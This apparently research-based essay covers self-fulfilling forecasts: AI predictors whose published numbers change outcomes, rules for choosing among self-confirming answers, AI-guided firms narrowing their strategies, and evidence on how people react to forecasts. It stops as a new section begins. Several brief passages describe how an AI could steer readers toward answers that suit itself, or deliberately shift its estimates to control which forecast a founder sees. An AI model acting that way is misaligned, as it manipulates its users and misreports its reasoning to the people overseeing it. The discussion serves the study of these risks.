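Even a frozen model may take its readers into account, for a reason unrelated to reward. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that historical data gives a model no incentive either to allow for the effects of its own forecasts or to ignore them. The training data contains no case in which the model's forecast changed the outcome, or should have changed it but didn't.

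Armstrong and O'Rorke's company with a baseline profit of 6 shows what this leaves open. Consider two forecasters that have learned equally well from old records:

| | Forecast if nobody reads it | Forecast if investors and customers will read it | Resulting profit once published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its readers | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Allows for its readers | 6 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The two forecasters give the same answers on old records, so no test on those records can tell them apart. They differ only after publication, when the forecaster that allows for its readers' reactions is right and the other is wrong by 1.8. Rubi and Johannes call the first "consequence-aware" and the second "consequence-blind". The consequence-aware forecaster doesn't need a goal of raising the company's profit. It reports 10.5 because that is what the company will earn. The consequence-blind forecaster can also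 do harm, since its forecast changes the profit too.

Nobody knows which kind ordinary training tends to produce. John_Maxwell argued for the consequence-blind kind. He said that a model might represent a forecasting program without representing that program as itself, and that it can't use its own answer before computing it. Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself. John_Maxwell thought this assumed too much, because most training data contains nothing about the model being trained.

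A forecaster may not need to identify itself as the AI making the forecast. If it can predict that investors will read an accurate forecast from some AI, and how they will react, it can calculate that the number must be 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues note that the training data probably contains many examples of people reasoning similarly about how others would respond to their predictions.

Bengio and colleagues choose the consequence-aware kind of predictor, because theirs has to answer questions about what would happen if a given forecast were published. They suggest adding small experiments to the dataset, in which predictions change outcomes. These would supply some of the examples that Armstrong's commenter thought were missing. To keep the predictor from steering anyone, they rely on giving it no reward for influence, rather than on keeping it ignorant of its influence. For the firm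 with three options, such a predictor could find all three self-confirming forecasts, and separate software with openly stated criteria would choose which one the owner sees.

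## The view that influence is useful and the choice among answers is the problem

An owner who pays for a forecast usually hopes to act differently after reading it. Heitzig therefore does not object to forecasts that change events, and writes that "the answer influencing the world is the point rather than a bug". On this view, the danger comes from questions with several self-confirming answers. Something has to choose one of them, and if an AI chooses, it could learn to favour answers whose consequences suit it, such as those that make the world easier to predict.

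### Forecasts that become targets

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. He later changed the period to two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moore's law turned from an observation into a plan for the whole industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association based its technology roadmaps on it, so that firms, investors and governments could plan research around the same dates. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace.

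A chipmaker can't produce the next generation of chips without new machines, and toolmakers won't spend years developing machines that no chipmaker is ready to buy. If both believe the same forecast, each knows when to expect the other to be ready. A forecast of somewhat slower progress might also have come true, since a firm gains little by finishing years before its suppliers. Physics still set limits, so no forecast could have made the number of transistors on a chip double in a week.

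People who plan around the same forecast can also all be wrong in the same way. Sarma and colleagues write mainly about forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They warn that the forecasters and the AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

### Warnings that prove false because they worked

Some useful forecasts never come true. Suppose a hospital model forecasts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone to those at high risk, and many of them never develop low blood pressure. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how anyone who then compares the forecasts with the results finds fewer cases than the model predicted and may conclude that it overestimates risk.

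For example, suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk, which is correct if nobody treats them, and treatment halves the risk. If the doctors ignore the forecasts, about 60 patients fall ill and the average squared error is 0.24. If the doctors act on them, about 30 fall ill and the error rises to 0.30. The model therefore scores better when doctors ignore it, even though twice as many patients fall ill.

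Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe the same problem in the early-warning systems that American school districts use to find pupils unlikely to graduate.

High accuracy can also hide harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To treat fewer of them, it starts using a model to predict who will live for at least six months, and gives radiotherapy only to those patients. The model predicts a lower chance of survival for people with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefited most. Those patients die sooner, which makes the model better at distinguishing survivors from non-survivors.

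A change in accuracy can therefore be a sign of either harm or benefit. In the radiotherapy example, better ranking of patients is a sign of harm. If a hospital had treated nobody and then began treating high-risk patients, worse ranking would be a sign of benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved this for a simple case, in which the hospital used to treat everyone alike and the model sorts patients into two groups. They also showed that if a model's predicted risks match patients' outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and was no use for deciding treatment.

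The forecast of zero profit would pass an accuracy test perfectly if the owner closed the firm, but would fail it if the owner instead found a real threat and dealt with it.

### Prices that anticipate a rescue

A respected investor's warning can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Suppose she says that private-equity funds, which buy stakes in unlisted companies, are a bad investment. Money leaves the funds, and managers with less to spend invest only in the companies they rate most highly. Returns then rise, and the warning looks mistaken. Clients who judge her by her accuracy may stop listening, even though her warning helped raise the returns.

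Market prices work as forecasts too, and people who could rescue a company often watch them. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) studied directors who use the share price to decide whether to replace a chief executive. Suppose a company is worth £80 million under a mediocre chief executive and £60 million under a bad one, and that replacing the bad one adds £20 million. Investors who expect the replacement will value the badly run company at £80 million too. The directors then see the same price in both cases and can't tell whether they need to act. If they do nothing as a result, the price of the badly run company falls to £60 million. The directors can then infer that the chief executive is bad and make the replacement, but that raises the company's value to £80 million, so the £60 million price was too low.

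Goldstein gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of Citibank. Regulators want to see a very low price before they step in, but if investors expect them to step in, the price might go up.

Bond and colleagues found that directors can escape this circle if their own information is fairly precise, because they can then work out how much of the price reflects an expected rescue and intervene when they should. With less precise information, they may misread the price and intervene too often or too rarely, and with poor information they can't learn what they need from the price. The model assumes that investors know the company's condition perfectly, so a better-informed market would not help. A second market might help if it traded a contract that paid out whenever the directors intervened, because the contract's price would show how likely investors thought a rescue was.

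### Three correct forecasts for one start-up

Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. If the AI gives no answer, the chance of success is 40%. If it answers 10%, 80% or 90%, the chance becomes whatever it answered.

In the formula Heitzig uses for the founder's reactions, a forecast of 75% produces a chance of about 74%, and a forecast of 85% produces slightly more than 85%, so a forecaster that started near 80% and kept correcting its errors would drift towards either 10% or 90%. But 80% is still a correct forecast if the AI gives exactly that number, so requiring the forecast to come true does not settle which of the three forecasts the founder should see.

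### Choosing the forecast that is best for the user

The founder would presumably like to hear the forecast that helps her most. Kim and Perdomo show how a system could find it. Their model estimates each person's chance of a good outcome under each forecast the system might announce. The system then picks the forecast that best serves an objective supplied by the user. One possible objective is accuracy, which penalises the squared gap between forecast and outcome, however bad the outcome is. Another is steering, which penalises only failures, whether or not the forecast was right.

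Kim and Perdomo proved that a single model can serve many objectives, including opposite ones, and do nearly as well on each as the best of a chosen collection of decision rules. The user can change the objective without retraining the model. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives, so adding more objectives requires little extra data.

The data have to come from an experiment in which the trainers choose announcements at random and record what happens. The model must also allow for the same announcement affecting people differently. In a version of Kim and Perdomo's example, a warning gives one kind of pupil an 80% chance of graduating and another kind a 20% chance, while reassurance does the reverse. Each kind of pupil, and each message, has an average graduation rate of 50%. A model that only adds the effect of the pupil to the effect of the message would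 predict 50% for everyone and could not help anyone choose between messages.

A school district could run such an experiment with thousands of pupils and two or three messages. Trainers would find it much harder to tell randomly chosen founders that they had a 10% chance of success.

The approach can also recommend a false forecast. If the founder cares only about success, the best forecast to announce under Heitzig's formula is 100%, which gives her a 95% chance of succeeding. If the system could choose only among forecasts that come true, it would announce 90%. But if a rival founder asks the same system and the market has room for only one of them, it can't correctly tell both that they have a 90% chance.

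### Choosing by a published rule

Bengio and colleagues let the software that releases their predictor's answers choose among them, using written criteria that auditors can check. One criterion they allow is how closely a forecast would match the result it produces. This can't decide between the founder's forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90%, because all three would match exactly. It is useful when no forecast would be correct, as with the owners who made £8 million after any forecast below £5 million and £3 million after any other. The software would announce £5 million and miss by £2 million, the smallest possible error.

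They also allow the software to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a harm the designers have named. Suppose the designers name the start-up's failure. A forecast of 10% raises the odds of failure sixfold compared with giving no answer, from 3:2 to 9:1, so the software's safety check might block it. The check would pass forecasts of 80% and 90%, since both make failure less likely than giving no answer does, and the software would then choose 90% as the safer of the two. If the designers had instead named job losses at a rival company, the software might choose 10%.

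So the rule can choose among the answers only after people have decided whose losses count. Bengio and colleagues accept that this decision is difficult and think people should make it. The advantage of a written rule is that the founder, her investors and the rival can all read it and object, which they could not do if the preference were hidden in a trained network.

### Reporting a set of numbers

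Heitzig proposes that the AI report a set of numbers, chosen by a fixed rule that relies on self-consistency. A founder who receives several numbers might believe the highest, the lowest, some group in between or none of them. A set is self-consistent if every such response leads to a chance of success that is in the set, and every number in the set results from at least one such response.

Although 10% is a self-confirming forecast, by this definition it is not self-consistent alone, because a founder who ignored it would have a 40% chance. For the same reason, every self-consistent set contains the baseline.

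Many sets may qualify, but one always lies inside all the others. Some sets, such as the full range from 0 to 100%, have the property that no reading can lead out of them. If two sets have this property, so does their overlap, because any part of the overlap is also part of both sets. The overlap of all such sets therefore has the property too, and it is the smallest set that does. Some reading produces each number in it, since removing any numbers that no reading produces would leave a smaller set with the same property. Heitzig derives this from a general theorem by Knaster and Tarski. A weaker definition, which requires only that the result of announcing the whole set fall inside it, would not give a smallest set, because 10% alone and 90% alone would both qualify but don't overlap.

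A self-consistent set exists even when no single forecast is correct. Suppose the doctors in the sepsis example treat only patients whose forecast risk is above 50%. A forecast of 60% then produces a risk of 30%, and a forecast of 30% produces a risk of 60%. The two numbers form a self-consistent set because doctors who read both will either treat the patient, making the risk 30%, or not, making it 60%.

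### The minimal rule and the even-handed rule

Heitzig's first version of the rule reports the smallest self-consistent set. For the start-up, the calculation begins with 40%, the founder's chance if she reads no forecast. A forecast of 40% would lead to 31%, so the set must also contain 31%. If she believed only the 31%, her chance would be 23%, and if she took both numbers seriously, it would be about 27%. Each new number allows more readings of the set, which add more numbers to it. The final set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, along with scattered points up to 40%.

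The calculation never reaches the higher forecasts of 80% and 90%, because the baseline is below the tipping point at 80% and every step leads down towards 10%.

The even-handed version corrects this by starting with the baseline and all the self-confirming forecasts, then reporting the smallest self-consistent set that includes them. For the start-up, that set is every number from 10% to 90%. When the answer can't affect the outcome, both versions report the single number an ordinary forecaster would give.

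Scattered points are awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only unbroken ranges. The minimal answer for the start-up then runs from 10% to 40%. For the company with a baseline profit of 6 and a self-confirming forecast of 10.5, the minimal answer runs from 6 to 10.5 if the company responds to a range no more strongly than to the numbers in it.

Heitzig's formula also gives the founder's chance of success after she reads each answer. She reacts to the middle of the range, but uncertainty moves her chance back towards 40%, and a wider range moves it further.

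| What the founder and her investors read | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |
| The minimal answer | 22% |
| The even-handed answer, 10% to 90% | 41% |

### What the founder could do with the range

A range from 10% to 90% does little to help the founder decide whether to hire staff or look for a job. If she reacts as the formula assumes, she ends up almost where she would have been without asking. She does learn that her prospects depend heavily on what people believe about them, which she could not tell from a forecast of 90%. She might use this to persuade her investors to settle on 90%. If they all did, the start-up would have a 90% chance and the AI's answer would still be correct.

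The founder and her investors would have to settle on the same number, however, because the formula treats them as a single reader. If she plans for 90% while they plan for 10%, the formula doesn't give the result, and the outcome is no longer guaranteed to stay within the range.

The choice of rule also affects the founder. The even-handed answer leaves her chance at 41%, while the minimal answer cuts it to 22%, about half of what it would have been if the AI had said nothing. Heitzig calls this choice "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which version is better. The designers would choose the rule in advance for every question, and the AI could not change it from case to case to get the results it preferred. This restricts the AI but doesn't make the rule neutral towards the founder.

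The AI could still affect the answer through its estimates. To apply either rule, it must predict how readers would react to many answers that nobody will publish, and no one can check those predictions against results. Heitzig lists this as an unsolved problem. Small errors can have large effects, particularly near the tipping point. If the AI put the founder's baseline at 79%, the minimal unbroken range would be 10% to 79%, while a baseline of 81% would give a range of 81% to 90%. An AI that deliberately shifted its estimate by two points could decide which of these she read. The fixed rule removes the AI's choice only if the AI's estimates are honest, which depends on how its developers trained it.

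For the firm with three options, the minimal rule would prevent the needless closure. The baseline of £100,000 is self-confirming, so that number alone is the smallest self-consistent set. Whenever the baseline outcome is self-confirming, the AI reports what would have happened without a forecast, although Heitzig rejects questions about that situation because they describe a world the reader is not in.

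But the owner would never hear about the long shot. The even-handed answer would include £10 million, which would give the owner a hint of the long shot, but also zero, which could still frighten the owner into quitting.

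## The view that AI forecasts narrow a firm's options

Some researchers who study business strategy fear that firms guided by AI forecasts will stop trying anything new. An AI that never mentions a long-shot strategy would therefore worry them, though it would reassure people who fear that forecasts will steer firms, because it leaves the firm as it was. In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, Neshenko and Ryall (2026) modelled an industry in which every firm lets its own AI choose its strategy. They proved that the AIs' forecasts of their own firms' results eventually become almost perfect, but by then the firms may have settled on strategies that are worse than others they have never tried.

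### Learning only from what the firm tries

The firms in the model choose among business models, meaning sets of activities and the resources that support them. In each period, which could be a year, a firm's AI does four things:

1. It starts from a catalogue of business models, which may have trillions of entries, including combinations that no firm has ever used.
2. It forecasts the results of each one.
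3. It picks the one with the highest forecast profit over a fixed number of years, and the firm adopts it.
4. It observes the result and updates its forecasts.

The AI receives results only for the business model that the firm adopted. Suppose the current model earns 100 a year and an untried one would earn 150, but the AI forecasts 100 for the current model and only 80 for the untried one. The firm keeps the current model, and the forecast of 100 comes true. If this happens every year for ten years, the AI will have made ten correct forecasts and the firm will have missed out on 500. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the firm's results would find no errors, because the firm has no result to compare with the forecast of 80.

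Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Everyone does what seems best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are right about the consequences of what they do but may be wrong about the consequences of what they don't do. A self-confirming forecast, by contrast, is a single forecast that is correct once its readers have reacted to it. The forecast of 80 is not self-confirming, because it would prove false as soon as the firm tried the business model. But it discourages the firm from trying the model, which is the only way to show that the forecast is wrong.

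### Why the AI does not run the test

The AIs in the model will experiment, for instance by trying the other business model for a year, if they expect what they learn to raise later profits by more than the experiment costs. That depends on how uncertain they are and how far ahead they plan.

Suppose the AI is weighing two theories, both of which predict a yearly profit of 100 from the current business model. For an untried model, the optimistic theory predicts 150 and the pessimistic theory predicts 62.5. If the optimistic theory has a 20% chance of being right, the average forecast for the untried model is 80, so trying it for a year costs 20 on average. The trial also has a 20% chance of revealing an extra 50 a year, which adds an average of 10 a year from then on. An AI that plans four years ahead would therefore run the trial, but one that plans only two years ahead would not.

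Suppose the hopeful theory has only a 2% chance and the average forecast is still 80. The trial costs the same, but the expected benefit falls to 1 a year, so the AI would have to plan more than 21 years ahead to justify the trial. If it discounted future profits by 10% a year, no plan would be long enough. Waiting wouldn't help, because both theories predict 100 from the current business model. Each year's result would fit them equally well, so the 2% would never change.

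The general proof relies on the same kind of learning. Each AI starts with a finite list of theories about how its choices lead to results, and gives every theory some chance of being right. Neshenko and Ryall assume that at least one theory on the list correctly describes the results the firm will see. As results come in, the AI gives less weight to theories that predict them badly. Its forecasts of its own firm's future eventually come within any chosen margin of the truth. But the AI cannot use these results to tell which theory is right when the theories disagree only about things the firm never does.

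Neshenko and Ryall describe the assumption about the list as strong and deliberately favourable to the AI. They also assume that the link between business models and results never changes. If customers' tastes or technology shifted, the old forecasts would become less accurate and the AI would have reason to reconsider its options, so the result applies best to stable industries. The theorem puts no limit on how long the learning might take, although Neshenko and Ryall think it can be quick. It proves only that the forecasts become accurate. Whether the firm has missed a better business model depends on what the AI believed at the start.

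An outsider would probably still call a firm in this position innovative if its one business model were to run a research department and keep launching products.

### When two firms are better off not knowing

Narrowing firms' options can even help them at their customers' expense. Neshenko and Ryall give an example with two rival producers, whose AIs can each set output at 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total output of both firms. At the start, each AI predicts that low output will go with high prices. It forecasts profits of 837, 778 and 534 for the three levels, so it chooses 22.5.

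Leaving aside some random noise in the prices, the results are:

| Output of firm A | Output of firm B | Price | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,013 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 1,125 | 844 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |

Both firms do better than their AIs forecast, which makes low output look even more attractive. Either firm could earn more by producing 30 while the other stayed at 22.5, though if both switched, each would earn less than before. Neither AI's forecasts show the possible gain from switching, so the firms keep prices high without any agreement or threat, and customers pay 55 instead of 40.

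### What a manager can add

Neshenko and Ryall studied three settings. In the simplest, the AI's list of possible results is complete. In another, the market sometimes produces a result that the AI had no category for. The AI then adds the category and resumes learning. Only a finite number of such surprises are possible, so its forecasts still become accurate eventually.

In the last setting, a human manager adds a business model that the AI could not have assembled from its catalogue. The example is a retailer whose AI has a catalogue that covers selling cheaply and selling high quality. The AI could combine the two without help. But suppose the marketing managers discover that shoppers disagree about what high quality means. The AI can't propose shops aimed at particular groups until someone adds this distinction to the data. It then has new options to try, and the industry may reach a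 better outcome.

Neshenko and Ryall give this role to people because they think current AI cannot sense that its own list of options is incomplete. They leave open whether this limitation will last. The mathematics doesn't depend on it, because an option added by another AI would have the same effect.

However, the manager may prefer not to search. Suppose a search costs 30, including the disruption it causes, and has a 50% chance of finding a business model that saves 20 a year. By Neshenko and Ryall's formula, that saving is worth 400 at a discount of 5% a year. The market then takes a year to settle, after which the firm has an 80% chance of keeping the saving and a 20% chance of losing the same amount to fiercer competition. The expected gain, before subtracting the cost of the search, is 0.5 × 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 400 = 114.

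Against this, the formula sets the 30 and the cost of waiting a year for the firm's existing profits:

| Current profit per year | Value of the current business | Cost of searching and waiting | Expected gain | Worth searching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 30 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 80 | 114 | Yes |
| 300 | 6,000 | 30 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 6,000 = 180 | 114 | No |

The richer firm turns down a discovery that would save it as much as it would save the poorer firm, because the formula counts no income while the market settles. If both firms kept their usual profits during that year, both should search. Neshenko and Ryall also offer a more convincing reason for caution, which is that new competition could drive profits towards zero. In that case the formula deducts only the value of the saving, even though a firm earning 300 a year has three times as much to lose from a price war as one earning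 100.

Proponents of this view expect firms that can raise money cheaply, such as utilities, to be the most willing to disrupt a market in which established firms are comfortable, because they can wait longer for the benefits. New entrants also have less reason to hold back, since they have no established position to protect.

### The missing results of cancelled projects

People fall into the same trap without AI. In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people stay confident in judgements that research had shown to be poor. They examined two possible causes: the feedback people get after acting on a judgement, and how hard people find it to seek evidence against their own beliefs. A firm that cancels a project because of an unfavourable forecast never gets the evidence that could show the forecast was wrong.

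For example, imagine a firm with 100 proposed projects. Half are good and would each earn £3 million, and half are bad and would each lose £1 million. The firm could use either of two AIs to decide which to fund:

| | Lenient AI | Strict AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects funded | 40 | 20 |
| Bad projects funded | 10 | 0 |
| Funded projects that made money | 80% | 100% |
| Good projects cancelled | 10 | 30 |
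| Total profit | £110 million | £60 million |

The strict AI has a perfect record and earns the firm £50 million less. Its 30 mistakes are all cancelled projects, so they don't appear in the record unless a rival tries the same idea. The lenient AI's ten bad projects appear as losses, and someone will probably correct the forecasts that led to them. A firm that judged its forecaster by this record would push it to be stricter.

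The firm could find out by funding a few cancelled projects at random. Projects the strict AI rejected would earn an average of £0.5 million each, so the test would make a profit. Those the lenient AI rejected would lose an average of £0.2 million each, which is a modest cost for checking.

Anyone who repeats what worked and avoids what didn't will tend to undervalue options that began with bad luck, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. They found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learners are more willing to try risky or unfamiliar options, but also persist longer with bad ones. An AI that learns quickly and forgets nothing would presumably be more prone to the effect.

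The effect can occur even if nobody gives up an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, imagined a learner who twice tries something whose results average zero in the long run. The learner then tries it ten more times if the first results were good on average, but only once more if they were bad. The ten further tries lower an initial average of +1 to an expected 0.17, while the single further try raises an initial average of −1 only to an expected −0.67. If results typically vary by about 1, about 59% of learners end up with an average below the true value of zero.

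Better reasoning only partly removes the problem. Denrell showed that ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for how little evidence they have, are right on average as a group. In the standard case with bell-shaped distributions, most of them are still too pessimistic, while a minority are too optimistic by a larger amount. A firm with one AI is therefore more likely to get a forecast that is too pessimistic than one that is too optimistic.

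### Language models that settle too early

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether language models behave like this. Each model played a consultant who assigned applicants from four invented groups to jobs in an imaginary city. It made 40 appointments and learned after each one whether the person had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the models did not know this.

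When a model appointed someone from one group and that person succeeded, it tended to keep giving similar jobs to that group. On a scale where 0 means that each group got an even mix of jobs and 2 means that each got only one type, random appointments scored 0.25, people scored 0.84 and the leading models averaged 1.39. The pattern varied from run to run, which suggests that the models learned it from early results, not from training. Newer and larger models divided the jobs more rigidly than their predecessors, and making their answers more random did little to reduce the division. Explicitly telling them to value diversity reduced it most.

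All the applicants were equally good, so settling early didn't reduce the number of successful appointments the models made. The experiment therefore shows the habit that the narrowing argument predicts, but not the loss of profit. The models were from 2025 or earlier, but the habit grew stronger from one generation to the next, so newer models may still have it.

### Language models as a source of options

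The obvious reply is that a language model can suggest new options as well as grade old ones. A manager who runs out of ideas can get a hundred more from it in a minute. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, cites *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) for the finding that models could already produce strategic options about as plausible as those of experienced professionals, especially for new businesses.

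The same introduction describes a study by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, who compared people with eight language models at finding useful analogies for business problems. People seldom used a bad analogy but often overlooked a good one, while the models rarely missed a good one but offered many that only sounded right. This suggests that a manager could use a model to find options they would otherwise miss, if they could pick out the good ones. But in another study in the issue, Kanis and colleagues found that people who worked on a strategic problem with a language model considered more factors in less depth, and predicted outcomes no better.

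The suggestions are also less varied than they look. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), from Columbia Business School, reports that models' product ideas match people's in novelty and quality but lack diversity as a group. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds, across more than 70 models, that each tends to repeat itself on open-ended questions and that models from different companies often give similar answers. Better prompts can make a single idea more unusual, but in the tests for *IDEAFix* (2026), the ideas from different models were still similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

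Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, found a similar uniformity in strategic advice. They had seven leading models choose between pairs of opposing strategies, 50 times each. Nearly all the models preferred distinctive products to low prices, and long-term results to short-term ones. In more than 15,000 further trials with GPT-5, adding details about the company shifted the answers by an average of only 11%. The trials didn't measure business results, so they can't show that the popular answer was wrong for any particular company. But if every firm in an industry gets the same advice on how to be distinctive, the firms that follow it will become more alike.

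The models' recommendations varied more on whether to explore new markets or make the most of existing ones, and ChatGPT's leaned towards exploring. So a language model's advice does not necessarily keep a firm in its existing markets. The greater danger is that it leads every firm into the same new market.

Romasanta and colleagues advise managers to use models "to expand options, not make choices". Neshenko and Ryall's argument gives a reason to keep those two uses separate. Their AI already has trillions of options in its catalogue, but the firm still gets stuck because the AI also decides which ones are worth trying. A hundred more suggestions would change nothing if the same AI forecast 80 for each of them. They would help if the manager tried some despite a poor forecast, or if a suggestion came with evidence that changed the forecast.

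### Whether the two worries conflict

Armstrong's owner asks the AI for one profit forecast for the whole firm, whereas Neshenko and Ryall's firms get a forecast for every option and adopt the best. If no existing plan could explain the forecast, Armstrong's owner looks for a hidden option. A forecast of £10 million would not puzzle Neshenko and Ryall's firms, because it would be for a particular business model, which they would simply adopt. Neshenko and Ryall also assume that firms carry out every recommendation, which experiments on deference to AI predictions can test.

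Both worries could apply to the firm with three options. Suppose the AI wrongly estimates that betting everything on the long shot would earn £50,000 on average. It then forecasts a profit of £100,000, the owner carries on as before, and the forecast comes true. If it correctly valued the long shot at £10 million, it could forecast that instead, and the owner might look for the gamble. Both forecasts are self-confirming, and which one the owner reads depends partly on how well the AI can value an option the firm has never tried.

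An AI that learned only from this firm's results might never correct its mistake. Each of Neshenko and Ryall's AIs serves a single firm and learns from that firm's history, but a commercial AI might advise thousands of firms. If it could learn from the few that had tried an option with a small chance of success, it might show another owner that the option was worthwhile, which that owner's own records could never have done.

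## Whether a number alone makes a firm change course

The owner Armstrong describes closes a healthy business after reading one number, and the firms in Neshenko and Ryall's model do whatever their AI recommends. Real managers must also consider lenders, colleagues and years of their own work, and they may not believe the forecast. Economists and psychologists have measured how people in business respond when told how well they are likely to do, though most of this research concerns judges, markets and head offices rather than AI.

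### Founders who learned their rank

Some start-up competitions are a close real-life match for the forecast of zero, because they give losing founders little more than a number. Howell (2021), in *Learning from Feedback*, used records of 4,328 young ventures from 87 American competitions, in which founders pitched to judges who ranked them. In 53 competitions, the losers heard only that they had lost. In the other 34, each venture received a private email with its rank overall and on criteria such as its team and technology. Neither the founders nor the judges knew that these emails were coming.

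A low-ranked venture is more likely to fail whether or not its founder knows the rank. Howell therefore measured the gap in survival between the upper and lower halves of the losers, and compared the gap in competitions that sent emails with the gap in those that did not. A venture counted as surviving if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016. Howell's estimates imply these differences in survival, in percentage points, measured from the upper half of losers who did not learn their rank:

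| | Founders did not learn their rank | Founders learned their rank |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of losers | 0 | +6.4 |
| Lower half of losers | −6.2 | −8.4 |
| Gap between the halves | 6.2 | 14.8 |

Knowing the rank widened the gap by 8.6 points, which is a 13% increase in failures, given that about 66% of all the ventures failed. Discouraged founders quitting explains only part of this. Howell concluded that the emails led near-winners to persist at least as much as they led the weakest to give up. The exact split can't be determined from the table, because the competitions that sent emails attracted more mature ventures, which may explain part of the +6.4.

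Telling founders about a low rank had no effect on whether their ventures later raised money, so the closures seem to reflect the founders' own decisions. Most of the closures happened within six months. An auditor's warning, by contrast, can ruin a company by frightening its lenders, even if its managers ignore it.

The founders had good reason to heed their rank, because it predicted fundraising even in the competitions that kept it secret. Among the losers, ranking a tenth of the field higher went with a 1.8-point better chance of raising outside money, against an average of 24%. Howell also found no highly successful ventures among the low-ranked ones whose founders never learned their rank, so the founders who quit probably lost little by doing so. This result supports Armstrong less than it first appears to, because the ranks were informative about the founders' businesses, while the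 number his owner reads is true only because he gives up.

Founders who had not yet incorporated a company or raised outside money were more likely to respond to their rank, and women responded more than twice as strongly as men. Founders paid less attention to a rank if the panel was small or the judges disagreed about their venture. Armstrong's owner, with an established company earning £100,000 a year, resembles the founders who responded least.

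Howell could not assign the emails at random, but the result held when she matched similar ventures. A single competition that sent ranks in one year but not in others also showed a similar effect.

### Inventors who carried on regardless

Many people carry on even after being told to stop, which is a much blunter message than a number. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, surveyed independent inventors whom experts had advised to stop developing their inventions. The advice was a good guide to an invention's prospects, yet 29% of the inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time.

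Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after the advice. Past spending also mattered, and someone who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza found that among people who had taken their inventions to a Canadian evaluation agency, those who had invested more time discounted its advice more heavily. People's overconfidence in their own judgement made no significant difference in either study.

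The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many inventors stopped because of the advice and how many would have stopped anyway. It does show that the assumption of perfect obedience in Neshenko and Ryall's model is far too strong, at least for people who own the project. An explicit instruction to stop is also harder to misunderstand than a forecast of zero, which leaves the owner to work out what to do.

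### Italian firms and the inflation rate

Larger firms also respond to numbers, but by small amounts. Every quarter the Bank of Italy surveys about 1,000 firms with at least 50 employees. From 2012, it told a random two-thirds of them the latest inflation rate just before asking them to forecast inflation, and asked the rest for a forecast without telling them the rate. In *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele (2020) compared how the two groups then behaved.

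When the reported inflation rate was one point higher, firms that saw it raised their own inflation forecasts for the coming year by 0.57 points on average. Each extra point of expected inflation led a firm to employ about 1% fewer people a year later and to use nearly two percentage points more of its available credit. Prices rose by an extra 0.2 points after three months, but that effect soon faded. From the first two figures, a firm with 200 employees that read a rate one point higher would end up with about one employee fewer.

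This is the strongest evidence that a number can change what a company does, because the people who saw it were chosen at random. It had an effect even though any manager could have looked it up. But Coibion and colleagues found that seeing it once had only a small effect on firms' beliefs after three months and none after six. A strange forecast from an AI may likewise matter less to an owner each week, unless the AI keeps repeating it.

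Firms' actions also depended on what they thought the number meant. Over the whole period, those that expected higher inflation became gloomier about the economy, which would explain why they cut jobs. When the European Central Bank's interest rates had fallen as low as they could go, firms took higher inflation as a sign of stronger demand, so they raised prices more and no longer cut jobs. Armstrong's owner also has to come up with an explanation for a number before acting on it. The Italian results suggest that real managers do this too, and that their explanations can change with economic conditions.

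The comparison is limited because the firms read a past figure for the whole economy, not a forecast of their own profit, and had no reason to wonder whether they had overlooked a project.

### Takeovers that investors disliked

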